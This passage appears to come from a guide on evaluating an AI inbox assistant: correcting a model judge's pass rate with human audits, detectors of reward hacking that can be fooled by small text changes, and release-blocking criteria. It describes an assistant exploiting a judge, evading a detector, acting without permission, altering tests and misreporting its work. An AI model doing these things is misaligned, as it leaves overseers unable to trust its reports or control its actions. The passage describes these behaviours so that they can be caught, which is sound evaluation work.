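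The team can still use a model judge if people keep checking a sample of its results and correcting its pass rate. Suppose the judge passes 75% of 10,000 mornings. On the 400 that people also audited, the judge passes 76% and the people pass 60%, so the judge's pass rate is 16 points too high. Subtracting 16 points gives a best estimate of about 59% for all 10,000. The team has to measure this correction again after each update, because a new version of the assistant may exploit different weaknesses in the judge.

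An audit stops being independent if the team optimises for it. Belenky and colleagues searched for text that would fool their detector, and could push its estimated probability that a run was a hack as close to 0% or 100% as they liked. In one case, changing a single token (a word or part of a word) moved the estimate from 0.3% to 88%. An assistant trained to avoid such a detector would probably find similar gaps.

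Even choosing between versions by audit score brings back regressional failure. The best of 20 equally good versions, audited on 400 cases each, will score about 4.5 points too high on average, so the team should audit its final choice on new cases. The team can still use what it learns from the audits, for example by fixing the digest, as long as it doesn't use the audited cases or scores in training.

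### What should stop a release

The team should decide what would stop a release before it sees any results, because a proxy score of 90% is hard to argue with afterwards. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update of April 2025 over its testers' doubts, partly because the user trial looked good. For the inbox assistant, any of these findings should be enough:

- The assistant deleted mail, replied to someone or spent money without permission. One confirmed case should stop the release until the team knows the cause and has blocked it.
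- Audited success is lower than in the comparison group by more than an agreed margin, or the sample is too small to rule that out.
- The proxy has risen while audited success has clearly fallen. Training harder on the same proxy would probably make things worse.
- One group of users is clearly worse off, even if the average has improved. If 90% of users gain 2 points and the other 10% lose 15, the average still rises by 0.3.
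- The assistant hid a failure, altered a test or reported work it hadn't done. The team can't trust its other results until it knows how often this happens.

The second rule can require a large sample. If both versions truly succeed 68% of the time, testing 400 cases for each gives a margin of error of about 6.5 points on the difference between them, which is too wide to rule out a fall of 5 points. Reducing the margin to 3 points takes about 1,860 cases for each version. A small company may have to accept a wider margin for digests and spend its auditors' time on actions that users can't undo.

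A worse proxy score alone shouldn't stop a release. If people spend less time in the app or retrieve more messages from the archive while audited success holds steady, the team should find out why, but the new version may still be good. For example, a longer digest could well increase retrievals because users would see more of the assistant's mistakes and correct them.

By these rules, the team should withdraw the update with the shorter digest. The comparison group is still using the old version, so the team can return everyone else to it the same day. It can then revise the update to restore the longer digest, keep whatever else was useful, and audit the result on mornings nobody has looked at yet.
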